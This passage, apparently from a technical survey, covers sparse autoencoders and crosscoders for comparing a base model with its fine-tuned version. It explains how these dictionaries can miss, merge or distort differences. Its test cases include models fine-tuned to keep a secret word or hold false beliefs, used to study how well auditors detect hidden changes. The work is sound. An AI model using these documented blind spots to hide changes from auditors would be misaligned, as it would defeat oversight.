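Narrow fine-tuning makes missed differences more likely. If a developer trains a model on a small set of bad medical advice, the change inside the model may be weak and appear on few texts, so a latent for it reduces the reconstruction error very little. Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder for this case. They designate 20 percent of the latents as shared, give them a larger activation quota, and add a term to the loss that involves only the other latents, $N$:

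$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert \left(h^{\mathrm{ft}} - h^{\mathrm{base}}\right) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \left(d_j^{\mathrm{ft}} - d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\right) \Big\rVert^2$$

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. A latent with two identical decoders contributes nothing to the sum, so this term rewards latents whose decoders differ. Its weight is only 0.005 because larger values harmed reconstruction. To bring out subtle changes, the researchers also had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran all the texts through both models.

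The test covered ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking cakes or a secret word it must not reveal. The Delta-Crosscoder was clearly better at detecting that something had changed. It found a latent that controlled the behaviour in all ten models, while a crosscoder with designated shared latents did so in six and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five.

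It is less clear whether the latents show where a behaviour came from. In several cases, adding the latent's direction to the *base* model produced the same behaviour, including harmful advice that this model did not otherwise give. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the capability but did not normally use it. A latent's decoders can thus be among the most unequal in the dictionary even though fine-tuning only activated an existing capability. The new term makes this likely, since it rewards unequal decoders whether a concept is new or just stronger.

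Kassem and colleagues also checked for invented differences by comparing a Llama model with an identical copy. All the non-shared latents had nearly equal decoders, with scores between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but it is not a hard test because identical models have identical activations on the same text. The difference in the formula is therefore zero, and the best solution is to make the decoders equal. Comparing a model with a version fine-tuned on more ordinary text would be a harder test, because the activations would differ without any interesting change in behaviour.

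Dumas and colleagues take the simpler approach of training an SAE directly on $h^{\mathrm{chat}} - h^{\mathrm{base}}$. Anything the models represent identically cancels out, so every latent can describe differences. In the KL experiment on Gemma 2 2B, this *difference SAE* closed 88 percent of the gap, compared with 60 percent for the crosscoder. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82 percent, so the advantage did not depend on a large dictionary.

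The comparison somewhat favours the difference SAE, because the experiment measures how well a method reconstructs the difference, which is what the difference SAE learns to do. Still, a method that captures more of the behavioural change is less likely to miss something important.

However, subtraction discards the information needed for attribution. A concept that rises from 0.35 to 1 and a new concept with strength 0.65 both leave a difference of 0.65. Telling them apart requires the two models' activations. Dumas and colleagues use these in Latent Scaling, which correctly gives a ratio of 0.35 for the first concept and 0 for the second.

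Latent Scaling does not help if fine-tuning moves a concept to a new direction. Suppose the base model represents a concept along $u$ and the chat model represents it along a perpendicular direction $v$, both with strength 1. The difference SAE's input is then $v - u$, a direction that neither model uses for the concept. Fitting this direction to the chat model's activations gives a slope of 0.5, and fitting it to the base model's gives $-0.5$, so the ratio is $-1$. A rule that accepts every ratio below 0.3 would count this shared concept as specific to the chat model. Researchers should therefore inspect latents with clearly negative ratios separately.

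Difference SAEs also work only when the two models use the same coordinates, as a model and its fine-tuned version roughly do. Subtracting Qwen's activations from Llama's would be meaningless, even if the vectors had the same number of entries.

### False sharing

A crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and represent a real difference as shared. Suppose the chat model represents a concept on 100 texts, and the base model represents an unrelated concept on 90 of the same texts, both with strength 1. A faithful crosscoder would use two exclusive latents, which fire 190 times in total. A single latent could instead fire on all 100 texts, with a chat decoder of length 1 for the first concept and a base decoder of length 0.9 for the second. Its relative norm difference would be 0.55, so it would count as shared.

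Under the L1 penalty, combining the concepts raises the loss. The penalty is 190 either way, but the combined latent adds a squared error of 9 because it also fires on ten texts where the base model's concept is absent. Under BatchTopK, the combined latent frees 90 activations. If each of them removes more than 0.1 of squared error elsewhere, combining the concepts lowers the loss. The BatchTopK quota therefore favors merging two concepts into one latent, as well as discouraging splits of a single concept.

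*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* may be an example. It compares a small ordinary ("dense") language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their decoders in the two models had cosine similarities near zero. The paper concludes that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models have in common. Adding designated shared latents did not solve the problem. Those latents had similarities of about 1, but only because the design gives them the same decoder in both models. The other latents classified as shared still had low similarities, some close to $-1$.

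However, the two models were trained separately, so they could represent the same concept along unrelated directions. For this reason, Jiralerspong and Bricken transformed the second model's directions at random in their artificial data, where even a truly shared concept would typically have a similarity near zero. The low similarities are therefore compatible with false sharing but do not prove it. A test would have to check whether the two decoders represent the same thing in their respective models, for instance by steering both models and comparing the effects.

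The same uncertainty affects the paper's main finding, that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer unique features than the dense model. The final crosscoder had 910 latents specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 in the shared range. If the crosscoder merged some of the mixture-of-experts model's concepts with concepts of the dense model, they would be in the shared group. The 910 latents also fired more often than shared ones, as one would expect if competition for places had forced several concepts into each of them.

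Low decoder similarity is more informative for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because most of their shared latents have nearly parallel decoders. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the less parallel ones often fired on a single token or in a narrow context, and suggest that these latents represent concepts the two models use differently. An auditor who examines only the latents in the outer peaks of the relative norm difference would miss them.

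Running Latent Scaling on the shared latents too would catch many such cases. For the combined latent in the example, the chat decoder would fit the chat model's activations well but barely fit the base model's, so the ratio would be near zero despite the score of 0.55.

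## When the lasso selects the wrong variables

A crosscoder can attribute a concept to the wrong model. A sparse dictionary can also make a more basic mistake, describing an activation with the wrong latents, even within a single model and even when the reconstruction is excellent. Statisticians have studied the same mistake in the lasso for about twenty years and know fairly precisely when it occurs.

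### Predicting well and selecting correctly

Suppose five of 1,000 genes affect a disease. A lasso might give those five roughly the right weights and also give tiny weights to twenty other genes. It would predict the disease well, but four fifths of the genes it selected would be irrelevant.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, distinguish consistent estimation from consistent selection. Estimation is consistent if the estimated weights approach the true ones as the data grow. Selection is consistent if the probability of picking exactly the right variables approaches 1. Neither implies the other, and they can conflict. Zhao and Yu cite earlier work showing that, even with uncorrelated variables, the penalty that gives the most accurate weights does not select the right variables consistently. The penalty shrinks the weights, so it must be small for them to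 be accurate, but a small penalty lets in irrelevant variables.

Explained variance, a common score for SAEs, measures only how well the dictionary predicts the activations, so the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested could score fairly well while missing most of the true features.

### The irrepresentable condition

Take a fixed dictionary whose directions all have length 1, and an activation $x$ that is a sum of some of them with positive strengths. Call the set of directions that are truly present $S$. The lasso looks for non-negative weights $b_j$ that minimise

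$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_j b_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \mu \sum_j b_j$$

Let $r$ be the part of $x$ that the solution leaves unexplained. Raising $b_j$ reduces the error term at a rate of $d_j \cdot r$ and raises the penalty at a rate of $\mu$. At the minimum, therefore, $d_j \cdot r = \mu$ for every active latent and $d_j \cdot r \le \mu$ for every inactive one.

Now suppose that the lasso has selected exactly the right latents. It still shrinks their weights, so $r$ is not zero but a combination of the true directions. If $D_S$ is the matrix with those directions as its columns, the only combination that gives $\mu$ with each of them is $r = \mu\, D_S (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1} \mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. A direction $d_k$ that is not in $S$ stays inactive only if $d_k \cdot r \le \mu$, which means

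$$d_k^\top D_S (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1} \mathbf{1} \le 1$$

This is the irrepresentable condition for a dictionary with non-negative activations. Zhao and Yu state it for regression in general, where weights can have either sign:

$$\left| C_{21}\, C_{11}^{-1}\, \mathrm{sign}(\beta_1) \right| < 1$$

Here $C_{11}$ contains the correlations among the relevant variables, $C_{21}$ those between the irrelevant and the relevant ones, and $\beta_1$ the true weights. To check the condition, we predict each irrelevant variable from the relevant ones by ordinary regression, flip the sign of each coefficient whose variable has a negative true weight, and add up the coefficients. Each total must lie between $-1$ and 1. If one doesn't, the relevant variables "represent" that irrelevant variable too well, and the lasso uses it to make up for what shrinkage removed.

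The condition does not depend on the penalty weight $\mu$, so tuning it cannot help. Zhao and Yu proved that if the condition holds with some margin, the probability that the lasso finds the right variables approaches 1 as the data grow. If the condition fails, that probability stays below 1, even if an oracle picks the best penalty for each dataset. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, gives the version that applies to coding a single activation, where the variables are fixed and there is no noise.

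Zhao and Yu demonstrate the failure with three variables and 1,000 observations. The first two variables are independent, and the third is two thirds of their sum plus a little noise. The outcome depends only on the first two. When their true weights are 2 and 3, the condition's total is $2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3$, and the lasso selects the irrelevant third variable first and never drops it. If the weights are instead $-2$ and 3, the total is 0, and the lasso can select the correct variables.

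The condition is hard to meet when many variables are relevant. Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several problem sizes. With 8 variables, half of them relevant, 34 percent of the matrices met the condition, and with 64 variables, none did. The condition is guaranteed to hold if every correlation is below $1/(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the number of relevant variables. For 100 active latents, this bound is 0.005, but two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

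That guarantee is stricter than necessary, because random overlaps partly cancel. For random directions, Wainwright found that the lasso succeeds if the number of observations exceeds roughly

$$2s \log(p - s) + s + 1$$

where $p$ is the number of candidates and $s$ the number that are relevant. When the lasso codes a single activation, each entry of the vector counts as one observation. An SAE with 73,728 latents, 100 of them active, would need about 2,342 entries, and Gemma has 2,304. So a dictionary of this size is right at the edge of failure even if its directions overlap only by chance.

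Learned directions overlap more than that. For *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70m and found pairs of latents with a cosine similarity of up to 0.99, so the irrepresentable condition probably fails on many texts. Their claim that dictionaries for language models necessarily violate the condition is too strong, since it always holds when only one feature is present.

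### A composite direction

Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be perpendicular directions for two features, say French text and legal text. Suppose the dictionary also contains a direction halfway between them,

$$d_3 = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

A French contract has both features with strength 1, so its activation is $d_1 + d_2$. Because $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular, the quantity in the condition for $d_3$ is $d_3 \cdot d_1 + d_3 \cdot d_2 = 2/\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$, which exceeds the limit of 1.

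The true pair and the composite $d_3$ both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the lasso selects $d_3$ because it has a lower L1 penalty. The true pair uses two latents with strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2, while $d_3$ uses a single latent with strength $\sqrt 2$, for a penalty of about 1.41.

Penalising the number of active latents instead of their L1 norm does not fix this, because the composite uses one latent and the true pair uses two. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input, and BatchTopK would therefore favour the same mistake. The sparsest description is itself wrong here, unlike in Complete Shrinkage, which occurs because L1 is a poor substitute for counting.

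The two rules differ when the features vary in strength. If the French feature has strength 2 and the legal feature has strength 1, $\sqrt 2\, d_3 + d_1$ rebuilds the activation exactly. Its coefficients sum to 2.41, compared with 3 for the true pair, so the L1 penalty still favours the composite. Both versions use two latents, so counting gives no reason to prefer either. Using $d_3$ alone would leave a squared error of 0.5, which is worthwhile only if the freed latent can remove more error elsewhere. Counting is therefore safer when feature strengths vary independently, but not when the features usually occur together in similar proportions.

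In a crosscoder, a composite latent can hide a real difference between models. Suppose both models represent the French feature with strength 1, and only the chat model represents the legal feature, also with strength 1. Separate latents would have a total L1 penalty of 3, with 2 from the shared feature and 1 from the chat-only one. A single latent for both features could have a base decoder of length 1 and a chat decoder of length $\sqrt 2$, which would reduce the penalty to 2.41. Its relative norm difference would be 0.65, well below the 0.9 of a chat-only latent.

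So far, $d_3$ was already in the dictionary, but an SAE can also learn such a direction during training. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the L1 loss rewards this in general. Whenever two latents with different directions are active on an input, a new latent pointing in the direction of their sum could reconstruct the input equally well with less total activation. With unlimited latents, the loss is therefore lowest for a dictionary that can assign a separate latent to every data point.

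The size of the dictionary limits this in practice, since a latent for French contracts is useless for French recipes. Composites should be most common for features that often occur together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports evidence of composites from earlier work. In that work, a second dictionary, trained on the decoder directions of the first, could often approximate a single latent as a mixture of a few simpler ones.

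### False selections among independent variables

*False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) shows that the lasso can select the wrong variables even when the candidates barely overlap. The lasso path is the series of solutions as the penalty falls toward zero from a value so high that the lasso selects nothing.

They simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent variables. Two hundred of the variables had a true weight of 4, the rest had a weight of zero, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. This is an easy problem, because ranking the variables by their ordinary regression weights puts all 200 relevant ones at the top with near certainty. Yet across 100 simulations, the lasso selected its first irrelevant variable after finding only about 32 relevant ones on average. By the time it had found all 200, about 15 percent of the variables it had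 selected were irrelevant.

The cause is shrinkage again. When the penalty is high, the lasso reduces the weights of the relevant variables so much that a large part of their effect remains unexplained. Su and colleagues call this remainder "shrinkage noise". Each irrelevant variable correlates with it only slightly, by chance, but with 800 of them, some correlate enough to enter the model.

Raising $\lambda$ makes it harder for a variable to be selected, but it also increases the shrinkage noise. Su and colleagues proved that, in large problems of this kind, no choice of $\lambda$ can give both few false selections and few misses. Stronger signals don't help, because the shrinkage noise grows with them, and the result holds even when the data contain no other noise. The L1 penalty in an SAE also controls both selection and shrinkage.

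The theorem assumes that a fixed share of the variables is relevant as the problem grows. In an SAE with 100 of 73,728 latents active, the share is only about 0.1 percent, and the lasso does better when fewer variables are relevant. But in a sparser simulation, with 250 observations and 18 relevant variables out of 1,000, 13.4 percent of the lasso's selections were false by the time it had found all 18. Without noise, 1.7 percent were false. SAEs often leave a tenth or more of the variance unexplained, and this acts as noise.

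### Penalties that shrink less

If shrinkage causes false selections, an obvious remedy is to shrink strong variables less than weak ones. Hui Zou's adaptive lasso, published in 2006, does this in two steps. It first computes a rough estimate $\hat b_k$ of every weight, for instance by ordinary regression, and then minimises

$$\lVert y - Xb \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k \frac{|b_k|}{|\hat b_k|^{\gamma}}$$

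with $\gamma$ above zero. Variables that looked weak in the first step now have a heavier penalty.

Suppose two uncorrelated variables of unit length have ordinary regression weights of 1 and 0.2, and the second weight is just noise. The ordinary lasso needs $\lambda = 0.4$ to remove the second weight, and this cuts the first to 0.8. With $\gamma = 1$, the adaptive lasso removes the second weight at $\lambda = 0.08$ and cuts the first only to 0.96.

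Non-convex penalties, such as SCAD and MC+, need no first estimate and, like Anthropic's tanh penalty, hardly shrink large weights. The L0 penalty, which counts the nonzero weights, doesn't shrink them at all. Su and colleagues proved that, for very strong signals, the L0 penalty can select all relevant variables with almost no false selections in the same setting where the lasso cannot. However, these solutions are harder to compute than the lasso's. Non-convex penalties can create many misleading local minima, which the lasso's loss doesn't have, and finding the best L0 solution can require searching through an enormous number of combinations of variables.

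Most of these remedies have a counterpart in SAE training.

| Remedy in regression | How it reduces shrinkage | Closest counterpart in SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | Selects with the lasso, then estimates the weights again without a penalty | Wright and Sharkey's extra training stage without the L1 penalty |
| Adaptive lasso | Penalizes variables that look strong less | A separate penalty weight for each latent |
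| Non-convex penalty | Stops increasing for large weights | Anthropic's tanh penalty |
| L0 penalty | Charges the same for every selected variable, whatever its weight | TopK and BatchTopK |

Gated SAEs have a similar aim to refitting, since they penalize only the selection step.

Chaudhry and colleagues applied the adaptive lasso directly to SAEs. They keep a running average of each latent's activation. To set a latent's penalty weight, they divide the mean for the most active 5 percent of latents by that latent's average, then take the square root, limited to between 0.01 and 10. They also add a small penalty on squared activations, because the adaptive penalty alone often collapsed when directions overlapped strongly.

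The results are mixed. At about 32 active latents on Pythia-70m, the share of latents that never fire fell from 13.9 percent with TopK to 1.3 percent, while explained variance fell from 0.76 to 0.72. On Llama 3.1 8B, that share fell from 88 to 55 percent, but explained variance dropped from 0.51 to 0.20. The comparison also puts TopK at a disadvantage, because it was run without the extra loss term it normally uses to revive inactive latents. The language-model experiments don't show whether the latents that do fire are the right ones.

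Auditors have another reason to be cautious about this design, because it heavily penalises latents that fire on very few texts, even if they fire strongly. Zou's weights depend on how strong a variable looks in one regression, whereas these depend on a latent's average activation over all texts. Any latent whose average is at most a hundredth of the reference value gets the maximum penalty, and the latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour could easily be among them.

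None of these remedies reliably removes the composite direction, and the adaptive lasso can even make it harder to remove. If the first estimate comes from an ordinary lasso that selected $d_3$ and set the coefficients of $d_1$ and $d_2$ to zero, the penalties on $d_1$ and $d_2$ in the second step are infinite, so neither can be selected.

### When the dictionary is learned too

When the dictionary is fixed, coding an activation is a lasso problem, and the irrepresentable condition determines whether the penalty allows the lasso to select the true latents. More training text doesn't change this, because each activation is a separate problem with a fixed number of entries. Theorems about a growing number of observations therefore don't apply directly.

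The analogy is weaker when applied to training. In regression, the true variables are usually among the candidates, but an SAE has to learn its candidates. If it never learns $d_1$ and $d_2$, no method for choosing among its latents can find them. Training may also never create $d_3$, in which case it does no harm.

SAEs also differ from the lasso in that their encoder predicts the sparse code in one step, which can miss the lasso's exact solution. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best sparse code for every activation. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) argues that a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, as in a standard SAE, is not flexible enough for this.

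Suppose the encoder scores each latent by taking the dot product of the activation and the latent's decoder direction. Statisticians call this marginal regression because it considers each candidate separately, and Su and colleagues show that it mixes true and false variables much as the lasso does. For example, take an activation containing 100 features of strength 1 with random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The latents for these features score 1 on average and the rest score 0 on average, but overlaps with other features add a random error of about 0.21 to each score. With 73,728 latents, about 11 of the 100 highest scores would belong to latents whose features are absent. A trained encoder can do better, since its vectors need not equal the decoder directions.

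Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much the encoder affects how consistently the same latents fire across training runs. They trained SAEs several times on artificial activations with 4,096 known concepts and compared which latents fired on the same inputs. For one design, the overlap between runs was 0.49, where 1 means the same latents always fired. The overlap rose to 0.91 when they kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that picks latents one at a time. A more powerful encoder, which refines its answer over five steps, raised it to nearly 1.

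On activations from Pythia-160M, however, the slower algorithm gave less agreement than the SAE's own encoder, 0.47 against 0.53. The five-step encoder reconstructed the activations better than any other design but reached an overlap of only 0.38. So a better encoder solves the problem on artificial data but not on real activations, where Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution.

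### When the data determine the dictionary

Several recent theorems give conditions under which an SAE or a similar method must find the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery if the features are so sparse that almost every activation contains at most one, if the dictionary has at least as many latents as there are features, and if no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The sparsity requirement rules out the composite problem because features almost never occur together, but real activations seem to contain dozens of features at once. The dot product requirement is also restrictive, since a space of 2,304 dimensions has room for at most 4,608 such directions.

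*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per activation. It requires non-negative feature strengths, a limit on the number of features in each data point, feature directions that overlap little, and at least as many data points as features. The number of features can be unknown, because its theorem identifies the smallest set that accounts for the data. But if two features always occurred together in the same proportion, that set would contain their composite instead of the two separate features.

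Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and the same latent activations, whether or not these match the model's true features. They first prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable latent activations. For example, if four dictionary directions lie in one plane, two different pairs can reconstruct the same model activations equally well, so two SAEs with identical dictionaries can disagree about which latents are active.

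They then prove that both the dictionary and the activations are nearly determined under four conditions:

- The reconstruction error is low on almost all inputs.
- Latents occur in varied combinations, so that no two always fire together.
- The strengths within each combination vary freely enough.
- Combinations of latents that occur in the data are close to perpendicular.

For the last condition, take all latents that are active on either of two inputs. Any weights $z$ on these latents must satisfy

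$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for a small $\delta$, where $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions. The composite example fails completely if $d_1$ and $d_2$ fire on one text and $d_3$ on another. With weights of 1, 1 and $-\sqrt 2$, the three directions cancel, so $\lVert Dz \rVert^2$ is 0 although $\lVert z \rVert^2$ is 4.

When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, they found that their original condition on the strengths was too weak and replaced it. The theorem's practical limitation is that two SAEs from different runs can agree perfectly and both be wrong, as they would if both learned $d_3$ and neither of its components. Disagreement is more informative, since two conflicting dictionaries cannot both be correct.

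Dorrell instead makes no assumptions about the true features and asks what a dictionary must look like if it minimises the L1 loss. One result is that two latents can coexist only if each varies enough while the other is off. A "labrador" latent that fires only when a "dog" latent does would break this rule, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain both, even if the network represents both.

Dorrell tested the rule on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. None of 14 million pairs of latents violated it on the kind of text used in training. The loss enforces the rule whether or not the latents are the model's features, so passing the test does not show that they are. The test is more useful as a warning sign. Violations appeared when he ran the same SAE on computer code and on French or German text, where its latents no longer formed an optimal description.

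Trained SAEs may also fall short of the optimum in these theorems. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occurred only together with others. In a simple two-feature case, the best possible dictionary is known to merge such features. The trained SAEs neither merged them nor recovered the full set of true features. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the learned directions typically had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the true ones, and about ten times too many latents were active. The experiment covered only 10 of 165 planned settings, but it shows that a trained dictionary can be wrong in ways that theory about the best dictionary does not predict.

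## How dictionaries of a single model split, merge and distort features

Instead of training a crosscoder, an auditor can train a separate SAE on each model and look for latents in one dictionary that have no counterpart in the other. This avoids Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, which happen when a crosscoder divides its latents between two models. But an SAE can distort a single model's features, and two SAEs may distort the same feature differently. The auditor may then report a difference between models that represent the feature identically.

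### Splitting

Larger dictionaries often split a broad latent into several narrower ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount an early example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a format that writes binary data as text, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

A simple case shows why training favours this. Suppose all base64 text has a common component of strength 1, letters and digits each add a separate component of strength 0.5, and the three components are orthogonal. Half of the texts are letters and half are digits. A single latent has to point in the average direction, which leaves a squared error of 0.125 on every text. Separate latents for letters and digits leave no error, and only one fires on each text. A dictionary with one latent for each of the three components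 would also leave no error, but two latents would fire on every text, and the L1 penalty would be 1.5 instead of 1.12. So once the dictionary has room for both narrow latents, both L1 and a limit on active latents favour them, and no latent represents base64 in general.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting with a spelling task, using Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They trained a classifier to recognise a word's first letter from one latent, then added latents one at a time. They counted a split when an extra latent raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1, by more than 0.03. For the letter L in one SAE, the second latent raised the score by about 0.08 and later ones by less than 0.01 each. One of the first two latents fired on words starting with a capital L and the other on words starting with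 a lowercase l. Chanin and colleagues don't consider such splits a serious problem, because the separate latents are easy to find and may even be more useful than a single latent for the letter.

Split latents are a problem for an auditor who expects each latent to have one counterpart. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) considers a latent that splits cleanly into several pieces. If a piece has a share $s$ of the original latent's energy (its average squared activation), the cosine similarity between their activations is $\sqrt{s}$. This is 0.71 for two equal pieces and 0.32 for ten. An auditor who requires a similarity of 0.9 would find no match and conclude that one of the models lacks the concept.

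Suvorikova and colleagues propose matching each latent to many counterparts, dividing its energy among them so that the matches are as similar as possible overall. If a latent split into ten pieces, the ten together would then account for all of it. Their experiments compare SAEs of the same model trained from different random starts, so it is not yet clear how well the method works between two models.

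### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the broad latent remains and its behavior mostly matches its label. One of the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B has a latent that fires on words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

Chanin and colleagues checked whether the model still represented the first letter of "short". A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, identified the letter correctly. The "short" latent's direction had a similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied roughly the usual amount of "starts with S". Removing the latent's whole contribution severely reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but removing only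 the part outside the probe's direction had little effect.

The sparsity rule rewards this arrangement whenever one feature implies another. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short", at right angles and both of length one. Whenever $v$ is present, so is $u$. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents whose encoders and decoders depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

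$$e_1 = u - \delta v, \quad d_1 = u, \qquad e_2 = v, \quad d_2 = v + \delta u$$

On a word that starts with S but isn't "short", the activation is $u$, so the first latent fires with strength 1 and the second stays silent. On "short" the activation is $u + v$, so the first latent fires with strength $1 - \delta$ and the second with strength 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$$

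which is exact for every $\delta$. The summed activations on "short" fall from 2 without absorption to 1 with full absorption, so the L1 penalty pushes $\delta$ toward 1.

The penalty in this proof ignores the extra length of the decoder $d_2$. If it also counts decoder length, as in the SAE loss given earlier, the penalty on "short" is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This still falls steadily, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Correcting for decoder length therefore weakens the incentive but does not remove it.

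Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 artificial features, one of which occurred only when another did, and found the same pattern. Full absorption turns off one latent, which the SAE can then use elsewhere.

Absorption need not switch off the general latent completely. In another artificial example with L1, the strength of the general feature varied slightly. When the general and specific features both had strength 1, the general latent fired at 0.22, but it switched off when the general feature weakened to 0.75. A milder form of absorption appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, absorption in language models is often partial too.

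Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They counted a case only if the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent clearly took their place, so they probably missed many. They tested only spelling, where one can list all the words that should activate a latent. Nobody has a complete list for a concept such as deception, so missing activations would be much harder to find.

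Suppose an auditor trains one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, and only the second SAE shows feature absorption. The base model's deception latent fires on all lies, including flattery. In the chat model's SAE, a separate latent fires on flattery, and the deception latent doesn't. The model's representation hasn't changed, but fine-tuning appears to have taught it not to treat flattery as deceptive.

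Comparing decoder directions would not reveal the problem. The two deception latents have the same direction, so they appear to match perfectly. The flattery latents have a similarity of only 0.71 in the simple model above, so they may look like different concepts. Checking the models' activations without relying on the second dictionary is safer. A linear probe for deception would detect deception in flattery in both models. Latent Scaling would also help, because it fits the first dictionary's latent directly to the other model's activations.

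### Hedging

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different distortion. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. They call this hedging, because the SAE represents several features imperfectly instead of one well.

The smallest case has two features and one latent. Suppose a second feature occurs only when the first does, on a fifth of those texts, and both have strength 1. A latent that points exactly along the first feature leaves a squared error of 1 on that fifth of the texts, or 0.2 on average. If the latent points a little toward the second feature, the error grows slightly on most texts but shrinks a lot on the others. With a share $r$ of the second direction mixed in, the average error is

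$$\frac{0.8\,r^2 + 0.2\,(1-r)^2}{1+r^2}$$

which is lowest at $r \approx 0.24$, where it is 0.153. When the researchers trained such an SAE, the second feature's component was indeed about a quarter as large as the first's.

If two features are negatively correlated and the SAE has a latent for only one of them, that latent acquires a negative component of the missing feature. A latent for French poetry could point slightly away from Harry Potter, even though the topics are largely unrelated. Raising the L1 penalty does not remove these negative components, since they don't make the latent fire more often. If the features are independent, the latent has no component of the missing feature, and the SAE's constant term accounts for that feature's average contribution.

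To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. As a control, they also continued training the original SAE on the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the components that the new latents now represent, so the researchers measured how far the old decoders moved along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with between 128 and 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but never reached zero. In one example, the old latent that lost the largest component to a new latent for CSS stylesheets was one for the HTML attribute that web pages use to link to stylesheets.

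Because hedging depends on how often features occur together, a change in that frequency can make it look as if the model represents the features differently. Suppose two models represent refusals and apologies along the same directions, and apologies occur only in refusals. In the base model, 20 percent of refusals contain an apology, and in the chat model 80 percent do. If each SAE has only one latent for both features, the best value of $r$ is 0.24 for the base model and 0.88 for the chat model. The two refusal latents then have a cosine similarity of 0.88, just below a cutoff of 0.9. The auditor would count the chat model's latent as new, although fine-tuning only changed how often refusals contain an apology.

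### Too few or too many active latents

A wide dictionary can have the same problem if too few of its latents are active at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0, the number of active latents, has a correct value, which is roughly the average number of features present. Most researchers had treated L0 as a free choice between sparser and more accurate descriptions.

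Their simplest example again has two features of strength 1. The first occurs alone on 40 percent of texts and together with the second on another 40 percent. The SAE has a latent for each feature but may use only one at a time. If both latents point along the true features, the average squared error is 0.4. Moving the first latent partway toward the second feature, while the second latent stays fixed, lowers the error to 0.154. If the second latent could also move, it could point halfway between the two features and reconstruct the joint texts perfectly, while the first latent reconstructs the rest. The error would then be zero, but even this best dictionary would mix the features, because the second latent would have absorbed the first feature.

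Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general result for features at right angles. Suppose that on some texts a latent fires for feature $i$ while the limit excludes feature $j$. Tilting the latent toward $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the error on those texts in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but raises it on other texts only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. For a small enough tilt, the reduction is larger than the increase, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. The proof assumes an SAE without constant terms. In experiments with such terms, uncorrelated features did not mix.

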